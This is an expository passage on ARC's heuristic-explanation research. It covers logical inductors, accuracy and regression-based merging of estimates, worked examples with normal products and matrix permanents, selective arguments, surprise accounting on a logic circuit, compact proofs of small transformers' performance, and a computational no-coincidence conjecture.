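We could correct the estimator that expects 7s by letting it learn from its mistakes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that does this for mathematical statements. It works like a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process supplies proven theorems, and the algorithm has to anticipate them in its prices. It sets the prices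 so that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits.

Traders could make such profits from persistent mistakes. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents as n grows, because a trader could otherwise keep betting against the error. Similarly, if prices kept rising predictably, a trader could repeatedly buy early and sell later. *Logical Induction* therefore contains counterparts of iterated estimation, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains informally that logical inductors do not expect their future beliefs to be wrong, on net, in any particular direction.

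This comes close to the principle of unpredictable errors, and it follows from a general rule about profits rather than a special rule for statements about the algorithm itself. However, Garrabrant and colleagues prove their guarantees only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long convergence takes. They call the algorithm impractical, and the guarantees do little to constrain any particular estimate on a given day.

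Logical inductors also respond to arguments differently. According to Christiano and colleagues in 2022, a logical inductor would not change its probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the heuristic argument for it. It would give such arguments weight only after they had led to good predictions, because it works by giving more weight to forecasting algorithms that have done well. Christiano and colleagues call this inductive reasoning. ARC wants deductive reasoning, in which the content of an argument changes the estimate. This difference is decisive for explaining a network, because success on earlier questions may be a good reason to trust a forecast that the network's loss is low, but it does not show what in the network makes it low.

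A track record gives a reasoner doubt about its own methods, which ARC's estimator lacks. For the prime pairs x and x + 1, iterated estimation requires the estimator, before it is given the remark about even numbers, to put its later estimate at 1, although that estimate will be 0. The equation holds, but no Bayesian could update from 1 to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by asking that a good reasoner not hold extreme beliefs about statements that lack a proof or disproof. A mathematician who knows that heuristic arguments sometimes fail would also stop short of 1. The Bayesian motive therefore fits arguments that overturn a presumption of independence much less well than arguments like the digit proofs, which settle something the estimator already treated as uncertain.

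## Checking average error and the merging of arguments

The estimator that puts the average of unseen digits at 7 satisfies iterated estimation, but if we run it without arguments on many different sums of 20 sixth digits, it estimates 140 every time, while the true sums average about 90. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues tried to base the principle of unpredictable errors on tests of this kind. They replaced the outer G in iterated estimation and error orthogonality with a true average over a specified distribution D of quantities, and called the resulting properties accuracy.

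### Having the right amount of a predictor

Let f be a rule that gives an estimate f(Y) for each quantity Y in the distribution, and let X be a predictor, meaning some other number that we can calculate from the expression for Y. The estimator f is X-accurate over D if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where E is the average over quantities drawn from D. With X = 1, the condition is that the errors average 0. With X = f(Y), it is that the error is uncorrelated with the estimate itself, and f is then self-accurate. If f is X-accurate for every X in some set of predictors, it is multiaccurate with respect to that set. The word comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it describes predictions that look unbiased to a given collection of statistical tests.

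Christiano and colleagues show that the definitions differ using an example in which Y is an expression of the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, such as 2 · 0.7 + 3 · (−5), and D draws c₁ and c₂ independently from a standard normal distribution. The estimator 3c₂ has error 2c₁, which averages 0 and is uncorrelated with 3c₂, so the estimator is 1-accurate and self-accurate. It is not c₁-accurate, because the average of 2c₁ · c₁ is 2. The other rows of the table can be checked in the same way.

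| Estimator | 1-accurate | c₁-accurate | Self-accurate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | yes | 13 |
| 3c₂ | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| 2c₁ | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 1 | no | yes | no | 10 |
| 2c₁ + 10c₂ | yes | yes | no | 49 |
| 2c₁ + 3c₂ | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

ARC describes an X-accurate estimator as one with "the right amount of X". If we add cX to f, for some number c, the mean squared error changes by

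c² · E[X²] − 2c · E[(Y − f)X].

When f is X-accurate, the second term is 0, so adding any nonzero multiple of X to f makes the estimates worse. Otherwise the best c is E[(Y − f)X]/E[X²]. For the estimator 3c₂ and the predictor c₁, the best c is 2, and adding 2c₁ gives a perfect estimate.

An accurate estimator can still have a large error. For example, 2c₁ + 10c₂ contains the right amount of c₁ but has a much larger error than always estimating 0. It fails self-accuracy, meaning that multiplying it by a constant would reduce its error. The best constant, about 0.33, lowers the mean squared error from 49 to 1.9, but the scaled estimator contains too little c₁.

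To apply the definitions to G, we have to change what an argument is. So far an argument has concerned one quantity, like the proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5. An average over many quantities needs an argument that works for each of them, so π becomes a program, such as "compute the first digit in the sum", which G runs on whatever Y it receives. G is X-accurate if some short set of arguments makes its error uncorrelated with X, and the error stays uncorrelated whatever further arguments G receives. A set is short if its running time is at most polynomial in the time it takes to compute X, a limit we need because the arguments could otherwise compute Y.

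These conditions don't mention G's estimates of its own output, so the special rule that satisfied iterated estimation doesn't help here. Consistency isn't enough either, because to be accurate for a rich set of predictors, an estimator must be able to use each one and combine them when it is given several at once. ARC therefore calls this a "completeness" condition.

### Merging by regression

Ordinary least squares regression finds the weighted sum β₁X₁ + … + βₘXₘ of the predictors that estimates Y with the smallest mean squared error. The weights here are the exact best ones over D, not ones fitted to a sample. Since no weighted sum does better, adding a multiple of any one predictor can't reduce the error, which makes the regression estimate multiaccurate. It is self-accurate for the same reason, because a multiple of itself is also a weighted sum of the predictors. Other multiaccurate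 estimators may exist, but this is the only one that is a weighted sum of the predictors.

This suggests a general way to merge arguments. G computes the estimate that each argument gives by itself, then combines the estimates by regression. If G always does this, it is self-accurate. Merging two estimates X₁ and X₂ requires the averages over D of X₁², X₂², X₁X₂, YX₁ and YX₂, so the method works only if we can calculate those averages.

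### Products of normal variables

Christiano and colleagues tried the recipe on products, because linearity doesn't determine how to estimate them. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be jointly normal variables with mean 0, let Σᵢⱼ be the covariance of Zᵢ and Zⱼ, and let Y be the average of the product Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ. The estimator gets the covariances.

An exact formula, known as Isserlis' theorem, dates from 1918. For four variables it is

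E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃.

This is the earlier cumulant formula with only the covariances left. If all four variables are the same standard normal z, each term is 1, and the terms add up to 3, the average of z⁴ found earlier.

For larger n there is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Six variables have 15 pairings, ten have 945, and twenty have about 655 million. For odd n there are no pairings, and the average is 0. Computing the sum in general is as hard as counting the solutions of arbitrary logical formulas.

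An obvious estimate adds up only some of the pairings, though their number can be large. Suppose we divide twenty variables into five groups of four and allow only pairs within a group. Each group contributes a bracket with three terms, like the right-hand side above, and the product of the five brackets covers 3⁵ = 243 pairings. With 200 variables, the product of fifty brackets covers about 7 × 10²³.

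For the distribution D, Christiano and colleagues draw each covariance between two different variables independently from a standard normal distribution. They make the variances large enough for these covariances to be possible, which doesn't affect the answer. Under this distribution, the terms for any two different pairings are uncorrelated, because at least one covariance appears in only one of them and averages 0 independently of the others. The square of each term averages 1. An estimate that adds up the terms for a set S of pairings is therefore 1-accurate and self-accurate, since the terms it leaves out are uncorrelated with those it includes.

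Merging two such estimates is more interesting. Call the three terms for four variables P, Q and R, so that Y = P + Q + R. One argument gives the estimate P + Q and another gives Q + R. Adding them counts Q twice, and the mean squared error is 1, no better than for either argument alone. Taking their average brings it down to 1/2. Regression gives each a weight of 2/3, so the merged estimate is

(2/3)P + (4/3)Q + (2/3)R,

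with a mean squared error of 1/3. Its error, (P − Q + R)/3, is uncorrelated with both P + Q and Q + R.

In general, if the two sets contain s and t pairings and have k in common, the weights are t(s − k)/(st − k²) and s(t − k)/(st − k²). It is easy to read s and t off from the brackets, but k is hard to determine.

### Why the overlap is hard to find

Christiano and colleagues proved that computing the overlap is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Finding the accurate linear merge is equally hard, because anyone with the correct weights could work out k from them.

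The proof turns a logical formula into two sets of pairings. Take the formula

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or z).

Variables appear in it six times, and each appearance gets four of the normal variables. We can represent "false" by pairing the first of the four with the third and the second with the fourth, or "true" by pairing the first with the fourth and the second with the third.

The first set contains the pairings in which every appearance of a variable has the same value, whether or not the clauses are true. There are 2³ = 8 of these, one for each way of setting x, y and z. The second set contains the pairings in which every clause is true, even if x is true in one clause and false in the other. Each clause has seven settings that make it true, so there are 7 × 7 = 49 of these. A pairing in both sets is consistent and makes every clause true, so it corresponds to exactly one solution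 of the formula, and here there are six. Both sets can be written compactly as products and sums of brackets, even for a formula with thousands of clauses, and the size of their overlap always equals the number of solutions.

This rules out an efficient linear merge (unless counting solutions is much easier than is generally believed), but an accurate merge doesn't have to be linear. We could instead add up every pairing that is in at least one of the sets, counting each once. For the four variables above, this gives P + Q + R, which is exact. In general, though, we would have to subtract the sum over the overlap, which is no easier to compute because it equals k when all the covariances are 1.

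Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm can, for every pair of sets of this kind, produce an efficient estimator of any form that is accurate with respect to 1, both partial sums and itself. A stronger conjecture is that no efficient G can be self-accurate and also accurate with respect to all such partial sums. It is stronger because an argument given to G could include advice on how to merge it with others. But the definition requires an argument for X to work alongside any other arguments, so its advice would have to cover exponentially many possible arguments.

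The conjectures allow a weaker requirement, that G merge two arguments accurately when it is also given a third argument about how they overlap. For a small collection of arguments, the list of overlaps would be short, but someone would still have to find the overlaps.

### Merging approximately

Since exact merges look hopeless, the next step is to estimate the averages that regression needs. Sampling random covariances from D works badly because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with n. With twenty variables, a single pairing is a product of ten standard normal numbers. Its square has mean 1 and variance 59,048, so estimating that mean with a standard error of 0.1 would take almost six million samples.

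Sampling pairings is much better. The algorithm of Christiano and colleagues estimates k by drawing random pairings from one set and checking what fraction of them also belong to the other. It then runs the regression with the estimated overlaps. They call an estimator f approximately X-accurate if the best correction by a multiple of X is small compared with f. They prove that, with high probability, the algorithm's output is approximately accurate with respect to 1, itself, and all the estimates the algorithm merges.

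The running time of the algorithm depends on the smallest singular value σ of the matrix of correlations between the estimates, which measures how close some combination of them is to being redundant. For two estimates with positive correlation ρ, σ is 1 − ρ, so σ is 1/2 for P + Q and Q + R. But two sets of 243 pairings that have 242 in common give σ = 1/243. The required number of samples grows as 1/σ⁴, which is about 3.5 billion in this case. For exponentially large sets that differ in one pairing, σ is exponentially small.

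For just two sets of equal size, this seems like unnecessary work, because the plain average of two nearly identical estimates is already very accurate. With many estimates, however, an exact merge may need weights that are exponentially large in the number of estimates, and small mistakes about the overlaps can matter a great deal.

Ridge regression, a variant that penalises large weights, would probably remove the dependence on σ. Christiano and colleagues believe the resulting estimator would be approximately accurate with respect to the merged estimates but not necessarily with respect to itself. They insist on self-accuracy because their definition measures the correction relative to the size of f. Without this requirement, an estimator could add enormous random noise to its output, making every correction look small, and so count as accurate with respect to every X except itself. They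 leave open whether some other efficient algorithm could satisfy both conditions.

### Three estimates of a permanent

The second test problem has the opposite character. Regression is easy to carry out, but its results are bad.

The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products that take exactly one entry from each row and each column. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The determinant has the same products with some of the signs reversed, and computers calculate it quickly even for large matrices. Nobody has an efficient exact method for the permanent. Harviainen, Röyskö and Koivisto describe a randomized approximation scheme for matrices without negative entries, so the claim in ARC's post that permanents can't be approximated efficiently is too sweeping.

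The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of n! products (n! = 1 × 2 × … × n), so multiplying an estimate of the average product by n! gives an estimate of the permanent. Different presumptions of independence give three such estimates. The row-sum estimate treats a product as using a random entry from each row, independently of the other rows, so two entries can share a column. The column-sum estimate does the same with columns, so two entries can share a row. The matrix-sum estimate treats the n entries as drawn at random from the whole matrix, so they can share both rows and columns.

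| Estimate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Row sum | 2 × (1.5 × 3.5) | 10.5 |
| Column sum | 2 × (2 × 3) | 12 |
| Matrix sum | 2 × (2.5 × 2.5) | 12.5 |
| Row × column / matrix sum | 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 | 10.08 |
| True permanent | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 | 10 |

The row-sum estimate is also the average permanent of all the matrices made by shuffling the entries within each row. Here shuffling gives permanents of 10 and 11, which average 10.5. So the row-sum estimate is the best guess for someone who knows which entries are in each row but not their order. Christiano and colleagues use this to show that, if D draws every entry from a standard normal distribution, the estimate's error is uncorrelated with anything else that person could calculate, including the matrix-sum estimate. The same is true of the column-sum estimate, with columns in place of rows.

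Merging row and column sums by regression gives an estimate that is accurate with respect to the row-sum estimate but not the matrix sum, even though the row-sum estimate is itself accurate with respect to the matrix sum. Because accuracy isn't transitive, the regression must include the matrix sum as a third predictor.

Let r = n!/nⁿ, and let b be the regression weight of the matrix-sum estimate when it is the only predictor besides a constant. For the merge of all three, let α be the weight of the row and column sums and γ that of the matrix sum. The error is uncorrelated with the row and column sums if

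(1 + r)α + rγ = 1,

and with the matrix sum if

2α + γ/b = 1.

Solving these gives

α = (1 − rb)/(1 + r − 2rb) and γ = −b(1 − r)/(1 + r − 2rb).

The first numerator in the 2024 paper has (1 − r)b instead of 1 − rb, which must be a slip, because the result would not be accurate. For 3 × 3 matrices, r is 2/9 and b is 2/5, so the row and column sums each get a weight of 41/47, or about 0.87, and the matrix sum gets −14/47, or about −0.30.

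### What goes wrong with positive matrices

A 3 × 3 matrix with a single entry of 10 and zeros everywhere else has a permanent of 0, because every product in the permanent contains a zero. The row-sum and column-sum estimates are also 0, because two of the rows and two of the columns add to 0. The matrix-sum estimate is 6 × (10/9)³, about 8.23. The regression merge is therefore −(14/47) × 8.23, or about −2.45.

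A one-line proof shows that a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Once the estimator has that proof, an estimate of −2.45 violates respect for proofs. ARC objects because there seems to be no good way to correct this estimate, not simply because it is unreasonable.

Replacing negative estimates with 0 for such matrices would raise some estimates and lower none, so the errors would no longer average 0. Christiano and colleagues consider a stranger fix that returns the same constant for every matrix without negative entries and uses regression for the rest. With suitable numbers, this might satisfy every accuracy condition and respect the proof. But it would give the same estimate for a matrix of zeros as for a matrix of thousands, and it would use none of the three arguments in exactly the cases where they work best.

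Besides producing negative estimates, the merge can be wrong even when every argument it merges gives the right answer. If every entry of a 3 × 3 matrix is 1, the permanent and all three estimates are 6, but the merge returns (41 + 41 − 14)/47 × 6, or about 8.7. As n grows, the weights of the row and column sums approach 1 and the weight of the matrix sum approaches 0, so for large matrices of ones the merge gives almost twice the correct answer.

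The regression weights make sense for the distribution they come from. When entries are as likely to be negative as positive, the row-sum and column-sum estimates are nearly uncorrelated for large n and account for different parts of the permanent's variation. It is then right to add them, as it would be for two sets of pairings with almost no overlap. A matrix of ones is very unusual under that distribution, so it has almost no effect on the weights.

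### Multiplying corrections

For positive matrices, a better merge multiplies the matrix-sum estimate of 12.5 by one correction for rows and one for columns. The row correction is 10.5/12.5 = 0.84, because the entries in a product must come from different rows. The matching correction for columns is 12/12.5 = 0.96. This gives the table's estimate of 12.5 × 0.84 × 0.96 = 10.08. The corrections to the twin prime count for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 were also multiplied together.

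Christiano and colleagues also derive this formula from a presumption of independence, for matrices of zeros and ones. Suppose we pick n positions in the matrix at random. Whether they all contain a 1 is related to whether they all contain a 1 and lie in different rows, and likewise for columns. The formula follows if we account for those two relations and presume that nothing else connects rows with columns. It never gives a negative estimate for a matrix without negative entries, and it is exact for a matrix of ones.

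However, the formula fails the accuracy conditions on the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of zeros and ones (counting 0/0 as 0). It gives 0.5 when the only ones are the two on a diagonal and 0.89 when there are three ones, but the permanent is 1 in both cases. It is exact for all the others. Its estimates therefore average 0.41 while the permanents average 0.5, so the formula isn't 1-accurate. It isn't self-accurate either, since raising every estimate by about 12% would reduce the mean squared error. That change would also make the estimate for the matrix of ones wrong.

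Christiano and colleagues improve the formula for these matrices by requiring the n positions in the matrix-sum estimate to be distinct. This cuts the average error on the sixteen matrices from 0.09 to 0.03, which is still not 0.

The formula fails for normally distributed entries because its denominator contains the sum of the matrix's entries, which can be close to 0. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, −5.9), the permanent is 0.1, but the formula gives about 27,000. Using the formula only for matrices without negative entries, and regression for the others, avoids such results but is still not accurate over D.

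The conflict is hard to avoid because accuracy is a test of whether adding a multiple of a predictor would reduce the average error. A sensible merge may instead multiply the estimate from one argument by a factor that depends on another. The sensible merge then fails the accuracy test, while a merge that turns three correct answers of 6 into 8.7 passes.

### Which distribution?

Fitting the regression to positive matrices would help with the example of the ones, but the right merge would still depend on the choice of distribution, which no argument about the matrix can settle. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the three estimates are 10.5, 12 and 12.5 whatever the distribution. Regression over normally distributed entries merges them into 10.5, while regression over the sixteen matrices of zeros and ones, again with a constant term, merges them into 8.2. Both merges are accurate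 over their own distributions.

Christiano and colleagues call this perhaps the greatest limitation of accuracy. They accept a background distribution as a temporary aid, but they want an estimator that doesn't need one, because an estimate is supposed to express what the given arguments show about one particular quantity. The difficulty is worse for a trained network. We could average over networks with random weights, but these don't have the structure that the arguments are supposed to explain. We could also average over networks from repeated training runs, but then the explanation of one network would depend on the others.

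For these reasons they rejected accuracy as a way to formalize the principle of unpredictable errors. The hardness theorem is weaker evidence than it may seem, since it covers only exact linear merges and the rest is conjecture. The example of the permanent is a stronger objection, because nobody would choose the merge there even though it is easy to calculate and satisfies every accuracy condition for the three estimates.

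By the time the 2024 paper appeared, ARC had mostly turned to what it calls activation modelling, an attempt to learn a statistical description of a network's internal activations that is detailed enough to answer questions about its behaviour. One would train such a model partly for consistency between neighbouring layers and partly for how well it explains the behaviour. Distributions are still a source of test problems in the research. For example, random permanents appear again in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, where the standard for an estimator is whether it can compete with random sampling.

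## Scoring the argument: length, remaining surprise and selective evidence

The requirements so far concern what an estimator does with the arguments it is given. A good estimator can still go badly wrong if somebody chooses those arguments to mislead it, even if every argument is correct.

### True but selective arguments

Nine of the twenty digits in the square-root example are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. If the estimator receives proofs of only those digits, it keeps 4.5 for each of the other eleven and returns 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. If it receives proofs of only the eleven low digits, which add up to 18, it returns 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. The true sum is 78, and the estimate without any arguments was 90.

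Christiano and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 using sums whose terms are +1 or −1, with nothing to indicate which. The true value of a sum of a million such terms is usually within two thousand of 0. An argument that computes only the positive terms raises the estimate to about 500,000.

If a sum has finitely many terms, more arguments eventually correct the estimate, although the estimator may need most of the terms first. If it has infinitely many, the estimate may never settle. Suppose each term is +1 or −1 divided by x^(2/3), for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the signs are random, the sum is finite with probability 1, because the terms largely cancel. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. So whatever terms the estimator already has, someone who selects the next ones can move its estimate up or down as far as they like.

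Proven bounds don't solve the problem. Suppose we clip this sum so that it provably lies between −1 and 1. Once the estimator has selected terms that add up to less than −100, it should return almost exactly −1, because the sum of the remaining terms has a standard deviation of only about 1.9. Selecting enough positive terms then moves the estimate to almost exactly 1, and the estimate can keep switching between the two forever.

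Letting an opponent reply does not help either. Suppose each term is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so the average is 0. Thirty terms might include ten 2s and twenty −1s. Two debaters take turns, one revealing a 2 and the other a −1. After ten rounds the estimate is 20 − 10 = 10, although the true sum is 0, because each reply moves the estimate only half as far as the claim it answers. With thirty terms, the second debater can catch up after the 2s run out, but in an infinite sum of the earlier kind they never do, so the estimate grows without limit.

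Christiano and colleagues think only badly behaved quantities like these cause this problem, but they do not know how to define that class. They write that the entire project would be called into question if selective arguments could keep the estimates of arbitrary quantities from settling.

### Blaming the estimator or the argument

In 2024 Christiano and colleagues considered two responses. One is that the estimator should detect the selection. Nine digits picked without looking would all be 5 or higher only once in 512 times, so a person who received those nine proofs would become suspicious. But correcting for the selection requires knowing how it was made. If somebody searched for the argument that raises the estimate most, the absence of a stronger argument is evidence that the true value is not much higher. An estimator given only Y and Π has no information about how Π was chosen.

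The other response is to leave the estimator alone and give the argument a low score. Anyone searching for arguments can then discard the selective ones, but the estimator still returns 109.5 when somebody supplies a selective argument. That may be acceptable for explaining a neural network if the people who rely on the estimate also control the search, but not if the arguments come from someone with an interest in the answer.

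### Surprise accounting

ARC proposed a score of this kind in 2024 under the name surprise accounting. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation,

and lower totals are better. The surprise of the explanation counts how many things in it just happened to work out, or how many free parameters it has. The other term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is for someone who has the explanation. The sum resembles the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models.

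ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight input bits. Two trees, each made of seven AND and OR gates, separately reduce the eight bits to one bit, and a final OR gate combines the two results. There are also NOT gates at various places in the circuit. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

Without any explanation, each of these outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so the total is 256 bits. Listing all the outputs, as a brute-force check does, leaves nothing unexplained, but each of the 256 entries is a free parameter, so the total is still 256 bits.

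A better explanation starts with the final gate. An OR gate with two unrelated random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each of the fifteen places in the top half where a NOT gate could be has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the eight circuit inputs, exactly one place in each pair has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, both places have one or neither does. These fifteen coincidences add 15 bits to the total.

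As a result, each input enters the two trees with opposite values, so the correlation starts at −1. At each layer, a pair of gates preserves the correlation if one is an AND and the other an OR, and on average removes it if both are the same type. If we treat the gate types as random, the correlation halves at each of the three layers and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, which leaves 91.17 bits of surprise.

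Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Specifying this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, which leaves nothing to explain.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
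|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| list of all outputs | 256 | 0 | 256 |
| final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| … and pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| … and pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The explanation "the bottom half is the negation of the top half" is short in words, but it is scored at 23 bits because it is true only if 23 features of the circuit match it. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the halves with an OR gate. That procedure fixed exactly those 23 features, so we have no reason to expect an explanation with a lower total surprise. For a trained network, ARC similarly suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour.

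The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation's length and reduces the remaining surprise by 15.08 bits. A search that required a clear gain at every step would discard the pattern and never reach the 23-bit explanation.

In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but this is not always the case. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating its output as random. When a network has simply memorised facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation unless another explanation has a lower total.

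The selective argument about the digits scores badly. Without any arguments, a sum of exactly 78 carries about 5.6 bits of surprise. Given the nine high digits, it carries about 13 bits, because the other eleven must then add up to only 18. The argument therefore makes the true sum more surprising, and its length worsens the score further.

We can calculate these figures only because we know the sum is 78. Someone estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe does not know the true value. One way around this is to score the explanation on a fact that sampling can establish, then use it to establish one that sampling cannot. A few hundred random tests would show that ARC's circuit very likely outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. The 23-bit explanation is probably still the best one for that weaker fact, and it also shows that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input.

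### Scoring explanations by the proofs they allow

Selective evidence cannot make a proven lower bound on accuracy too high, because leaving out favourable facts can only weaken the bound. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) score an explanation of a network by how short a proof it allows and how close the proven bound is to the network's true accuracy.

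Researchers trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in their random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The average accuracy was 99.92%. They found that the networks use a simple method. Each transformer's attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each input number receives, gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one. The network then copies the numbers with the most weight to its output.

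Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a theorem that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Since the theorem is short, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. They devised 102 proof strategies of this kind.

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million of them. A second strategy, called the cubic proof, only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, the network must be right on the input 5, 20, 63, 9 if it is right on the inputs that have the same largest number, 63, and the same last number, 9, and otherwise contain only 5s or only 20s. The other hundred strategies are subcubic, so they can't check every combination of three numbers. Many of them replace the table of attention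 weights with its main component, which is about 620 times as strong as the next, and assume the largest error that the rest could cause.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without "mean+diff" | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The "mean+diff" trick in the last row shows how knowledge of a network can improve a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts: y, which is either 0 or 10, and −y plus a little noise. If we take the worst case of each part separately, we get 0 and about −10, so we can guarantee only that the score is at least about −10. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can add its average for each y to the first part before taking the worst case. The two cancel, so we can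 guarantee a minimum score of almost 0.

Gross and colleagues also estimated how much of each network's behaviour a proof leaves unexplained, by counting the free parameters one would still have to fill in by observation. The count falls from about 2³⁰ for brute force to 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹³ for the subcubic one. Among proofs of equal length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was close to a single component. The evidence is modest, since the fit explained 41% of the variation in the clearest case, but it supports using tightness to judge how faithful an explanation is.

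### Why the bounds become loose

The main obstacle was noise without any known structure. The table of attention weights is a product of several matrices, and replacing the table with its main component causes little error. Doing the same to each matrix separately takes less computation, but the proof must then allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. This worst-case error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the bound useless.

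This is why ARC does not expect such proofs to extend to large networks. In one image-recognition network, for example, an early curve detector feeds a later one. Any proof about the later detector would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume there is none until somebody finds one, which is the presumption of independence again.

Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the same four-number network while visiting ARC. It roughly follows the cubic proof, but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are. Unlike a proven lower bound, however, such an estimate can exceed the true accuracy.

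Proof length and tightness are also hard to use as a score because they come in different units. They don't determine whether 95% with 34 million operations is a better explanation than 70% with 2 million. Surprise accounting would give one total in bits, but Wu left that calculation open for this network.

### Compact proofs since 2024

Gross and colleagues' networks had only one layer and no multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of nonlinear units that most transformers contain. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to an MLP in a transformer trained on addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock. They found that each unit in effect computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, so together the units approximate an integral. This let them aim for a bound that takes an amount of computation proportional only to the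 number of parameters in the MLP.

Compact proofs can also help settle disagreements. Researchers had proposed rival accounts of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rearrangements of four objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turns these accounts into proofs and reports that its own interpretation gives tighter bounds from shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to assess how accurate and simple a mechanistic explanation is, whatever technique produced it.

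In all this work somebody still had to write the proof for each kind of network by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines an automatic route. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activations in many layers of a model by a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof compares the model's real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, layer by layer:

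error after a layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + new error in the layer,

where K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference. If K were 2 in every layer, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers.

Part of the new error arises because the proof treats features separately, while in the model several of them affect the same unit. In ordinary crosscoders for a small model that writes children's stories, the largest feature at an MLP unit accounted for 30% of the total on average. Penalising these interactions during training raised the share to 60% while barely reducing reconstruction accuracy. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each unit of one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

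This makes the bounds informative for a single MLP layer, but they are still vacuous for the whole model. Since 2024, researchers have extended the approach to nonlinear units and found a way to automate it in principle, but worst-case errors still accumulate across layers.

### Must a good explanation exist?

A score can only compare explanations that somebody has found. ARC is confident that good ones exist because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle. He proposed that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, we would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

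ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never map two inputs to the same output. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

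Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that there is an efficient algorithm V that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and accepts or rejects. V must accept every circuit with the property for at least one reasonably short piece of advice, and must reject 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given.

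The 99% matters because if V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Few computer scientists believe that NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Because V may make some mistakes, the advice can be a good reason to think a circuit has the property, without being a proof.

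ARC first considered a simpler coincidence, a circuit that always outputs 1, but V could have tested for that without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC acknowledges that the current version might also be true for some uninteresting reason, because the advice doesn't have to describe the circuit's structure.

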